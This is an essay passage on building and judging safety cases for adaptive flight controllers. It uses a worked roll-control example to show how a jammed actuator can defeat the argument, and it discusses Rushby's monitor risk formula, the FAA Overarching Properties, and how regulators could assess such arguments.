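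Safety engineers normally derive argument patterns from successful safety cases, but in 2007 there were no safety cases for adaptive flight control. So the York team worked from first principles, and thought it very unlikely that all their patterns would last.

### A short example

Suppose the one-variable aircraft has two control surfaces, each with its own actuator and each providing half of the total control effect, *b* = 2. If one actuator fails and its surface trails freely in the airflow, *b* falls to about 1. The fixed controller then makes the aircraft roll a third faster than commanded. Suppose this is hazardous but not catastrophic, and that an actuator fails once in 100,000 flight hours. An adaptive controller takes over only after such a failure.

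| Part of the argument | Content (invented numbers) |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The adaptive controller makes flight after one actuator failure acceptably safe, without making a healthy aircraft unacceptably dangerous |
| Sub-claim 1: it works when needed | In at least 99% of failures, the roll rate is within 20% of a constant command after 5 seconds |
| Evidence | 300 simulated failures on the real flight computer, all successful |
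| Sub-claim 2: it is safe when not needed | It takes over a healthy aircraft at most once in 100,000 flight hours, and at most one in 10,000 of these takeovers destroys the aircraft |
| Evidence | 300,000 flight hours with the failure detector disconnected from the controls and no false alarm, and 30,000 simulated false takeovers without a loss |
| Sub-claim 3: it cannot learn dangerous gains | The feedback gain stays between −6 and −1.5, and the aircraft stays stable throughout that range |
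| Evidence | Level A tests of the software that limits the gain, and a stability analysis that includes changing gains and the 0.1-second delay |
| Assumption about the plant | After one failure the surface trails freely, *b* is between 0.83 and 1.2, *a* is still 1, the delay is at most 0.1 seconds, and nothing else makes the aircraft roll |

The argument combines these parts mostly by multiplication. If an actuator fails once in 100,000 hours and 1% of recoveries are unsuccessful, a hazardous event occurs once in ten million hours, which is the customary limit. The figures for false takeovers likewise give one catastrophe in a billion hours. The third sub-claim rules out gains that the simulations might have missed.

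This is a favourable case for adaptation, because a sensor can detect the failure by comparing the surface's commanded position with its actual one.

### What would defeat it

The failed surface might jam instead of trailing. If it jams at full deflection, the other surface has to stay at full opposite deflection to cancel the rolling force. It cannot deflect any further to stop a roll in the direction of the jam, and because the aircraft is unstable by itself, that roll grows. The top claim would then be false even if the detector and the gain limits worked perfectly and every test in the table were valid.

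Even a mild jam can leave the aircraft rolling when the pilot has commanded no roll. Suppose the jammed surface pushes the roll rate up by 1 per second. The adaptive controller has no term that can cancel a constant push when the command is zero, so it keeps strengthening its feedback gain until the gain reaches its limit of −6. The aircraft then settles at a roll rate of 0.2.

The second sub-claim has a less obvious weakness. Multiplying its two figures is valid only if false alarms occur in the same mix of conditions as the 30,000 simulations. If false alarms in actual flight happened mainly in heavy turbulence close to the ground, and one takeover in a hundred there were fatal, the rate would be one catastrophe in ten million hours, a hundred times the limit.

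Rushby gives a formula for the risk of a monitored system like this one. The part for unnecessary switching is

(1 − f)·c₂·P

where *f* is the fraction of flights that need the adaptive mode, c₂ is the cost of switching when nothing is wrong, and *P* is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, meaning that it would ever switch wrongly. Since *f* is tiny, the first factor is almost 1. With one fatal takeover in 10,000, *P* has to be below one in 100,000 to keep the risk under one in a billion per flight.

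This is demanding, because Rushby estimates that Level A may reduce the probability of imperfection to only about one in 10,000. However, the formula is cautious because it treats an imperfect monitor as if it switched wrongly on every healthy flight, so long trials without a false alarm can support a lower risk estimate. Such trials do not help with what Rushby considers the most likely imperfection, a flawed safety case that leads engineers to monitor the wrong thing. In the example, a detector would have this fault if it detected that a surface had stopped responding but not where it had stopped.

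A reviewer could also ask whether the aircraft needs to learn anything. A stored pair of gains, −5 and 4, would keep the roll rate within 6% of the command for every *b* in the assumed range, and within 20% for *b* as low as 0.6. The developer would therefore fail the York test of whether adaptation is necessary. To pass it, the developer would have to include failures that leave even less control, and show that such failures occur and that the adaptive controller can handle them.

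A good conventional safety assessment should also raise the possibility of a jam. The explicit argument helps by putting the assumption that the surface "trails freely" next to the claim that depends on it. The developer can then add a jam detector, redesign the actuator or narrow the claim, but rewording the argument does not change how the aircraft behaves when a surface jams.

### Overarching Properties

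In December 2015, the FAA sponsored a workshop to reduce the many objectives for aircraft systems, software and electronics to a few general ones. The group that grew out of it settled on three Overarching Properties, which Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, explains:

- **Intent:** the written record of what the product should do is correct and complete with respect to what the stakeholders want. Stakeholders include the regulators and the safety engineers.
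- **Correctness:** the product does what the record says under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the record does not require has no unacceptable effect on safety.

For example, the third property allows a manufacturer to reuse a component with functions the new aircraft doesn't need, as long as those functions are harmless. The group meant the three properties as an alternative to existing guidance such as DO-178C, which manufacturers could continue to use.

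It seems possible to state intent without a plant model. "After an actuator fails, the aircraft must be able to land safely" is a clear statement of intent that anyone could write. An adaptive controller's reference model also records a desired response without describing the aircraft. *From Skepticism to Understanding* (Daw and Holloway, 2025) mentions a drone study in which a physical model replaced the usual written requirements.

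However, the stakeholders' wishes must include every constraint that the safety assessment identifies, and engineers can't identify those constraints without knowing what a failure would do to the aircraft. In the worked argument, they would need to know that a jammed surface can use up all the control available from the other one. A short statement of intent may be possible without a plant model, but engineers cannot show that it is complete without knowing how the aircraft behaves after each failure.

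The definitions allow this gap because they assume that stakeholders know enough to express what they want, and an applicant has to state this assumption but not justify it. For damaged aircraft, that knowledge is in doubt. Holloway bases the assumption on aviation's long record of competent practice and suggests requiring applicants to demonstrate it if future events contradict it. Adaptive control for unforeseen damage seems a good reason to require that now.

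Correctness has a similar limit, because foreseeable conditions cover only "all known normal and abnormal conditions". Damage that nobody has thought of falls outside them. An applicant could therefore show correctness without any evidence about the emergencies the controller is meant to handle, though Holloway warns against dismissing a condition just because it is improbable.

Nobody has proved that the three properties are enough to justify approval. Holloway reports that sceptics had been invited since 2016 to describe a product that had all three and still should not fly, and that nobody had done so by 2019. The lack of a counterexample is weaker evidence than it sounds, because some failures hardly count against the properties if one assumes from the start that the stakeholders knew what to ask for. One example is the X-15's adaptive controller, which met its specification and still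 failed in conditions its designers had not foreseen.

### Trials on learned functions

Daw and Holloway list several trials of arguments based on the Overarching Properties. The machine-learning trials all concern functions that are easier to specify than an adaptive flight controller. A 2025 study by Späth and colleagues, including Daw and Holloway, covers a system that uses camera images to guide aircraft to a runway, a collision-avoidance network, and an engine-condition monitor.

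The safety argument for the collision-avoidance network combines formal verification with safety nets that operate in flight. The network's intended behavior is easy to state because it imitates a logic table that engineers have already validated. No such table exists for a controller that has to learn how a damaged aircraft responds.

An earlier trial on a neural network that monitors a backup battery is more informative about incomplete specifications. The team established innocuity but could not fully demonstrate intent or correctness, because they could not show that their data were representative. Daw and Holloway reasonably count this as a success because it identified a gap, but a developer who needs approval would still have to find better data.

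They conclude that real and realistic projects are using the properties successfully. The evidence for learned functions supports a more modest conclusion, that engineers can structure an argument this way and find what is missing from it. It does not show that authorities would accept such an argument for a function that can destroy an aircraft, and some of it comes from people who developed the method.

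### Who can judge the argument?

Rushby reports that the review of the 2006 crash of a British Nimrod military aircraft found the aircraft's safety case worthless. He supports safety cases but acknowledges that large ones can look plausible and still contain errors. John Knight of the University of Virginia found flaws in several safety cases.

Rushby proposes checking the logic of a safety argument by computer. He tried this on part of the A340's fuel system, in which two computers perform the same calculation and a checker compares their outputs. The program could not verify that the pair was safe until he had added three assumptions, including that if both computers are faulty, their outputs differ. An engineer could easily overlook the possibility that two faulty computers might agree. However, the program cannot check whether the assumption is true. Similarly, it could show that the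 worked argument depends on the failed surface trailing freely, but engineers would need knowledge of the actuator to determine whether it will.

Confirmation bias is harder to deal with. A team that has to argue that its controller is safe will tend to look for supporting evidence, and to stop looking once the argument seems complete. In the example, the team might choose 300 actuator failures similar to those it used to tune the controller. The results would be accurate, but the 99% figure would mean little. Independent assessors can reduce this bias, particularly if they choose some of the failures themselves and are rewarded for finding a defeater. But they may share the team's blind spots if both rely on the same simulation.

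Evidence that a team followed the best available methods is not enough either, because those methods may not be good enough for a controller that learns. In 2008 Jacklin listed a "certification case" for such systems among the things researchers still had to develop. Alexander and colleagues partly answer this objection by supporting the safety claim mainly with evidence about the product itself and using evidence about how the team worked as secondary support.

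The strength of an argument is hard to judge even when all the evidence is sound. The group behind the Overarching Properties spent most of 2017 and 2018 trying to write criteria for deciding whether a product has them. Case studies exposed deficiencies in those criteria, so the group turned to explicit arguments. Holloway admits that the standard ways of evaluating arguments are not foolproof and take training and experience. *An Introduction to Constructing and Assessing Overarching Properties Related Arguments (OPRAs)* (Wasson and Holloway, 2022) is a later guide to evaluating them.

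An authority would also have to change how it works. It now usually negotiates how an applicant will meet objectives the standard has already set. Daw and Holloway write that with the Overarching Properties, the applicant also has to propose and justify the objectives. For the worked argument, the authority would have to decide whether 99% is high enough and whether a *b* of 0.83 is low enough, and it could not look up either number.

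Defenders of safety cases can reply that the strength of existing standards is also uncertain. Graydon and Holloway write in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that little is known about whether standards for safety-critical software work, despite aviation's good safety record. Rushby suspects that experienced companies and cautious design contributed to that record, along with DO-178B.

The reply is a reasonable defence of safety cases in general, but it helps less with adaptive controllers, which lack the long safety record of conventional ones. Rushby sees the experience accumulated in a standard as a "floor" that makes adequate safety very likely. One way to keep that floor is to use DO-178C for the software and an explicit argument for the learned behaviour and the assumptions about the aircraft.
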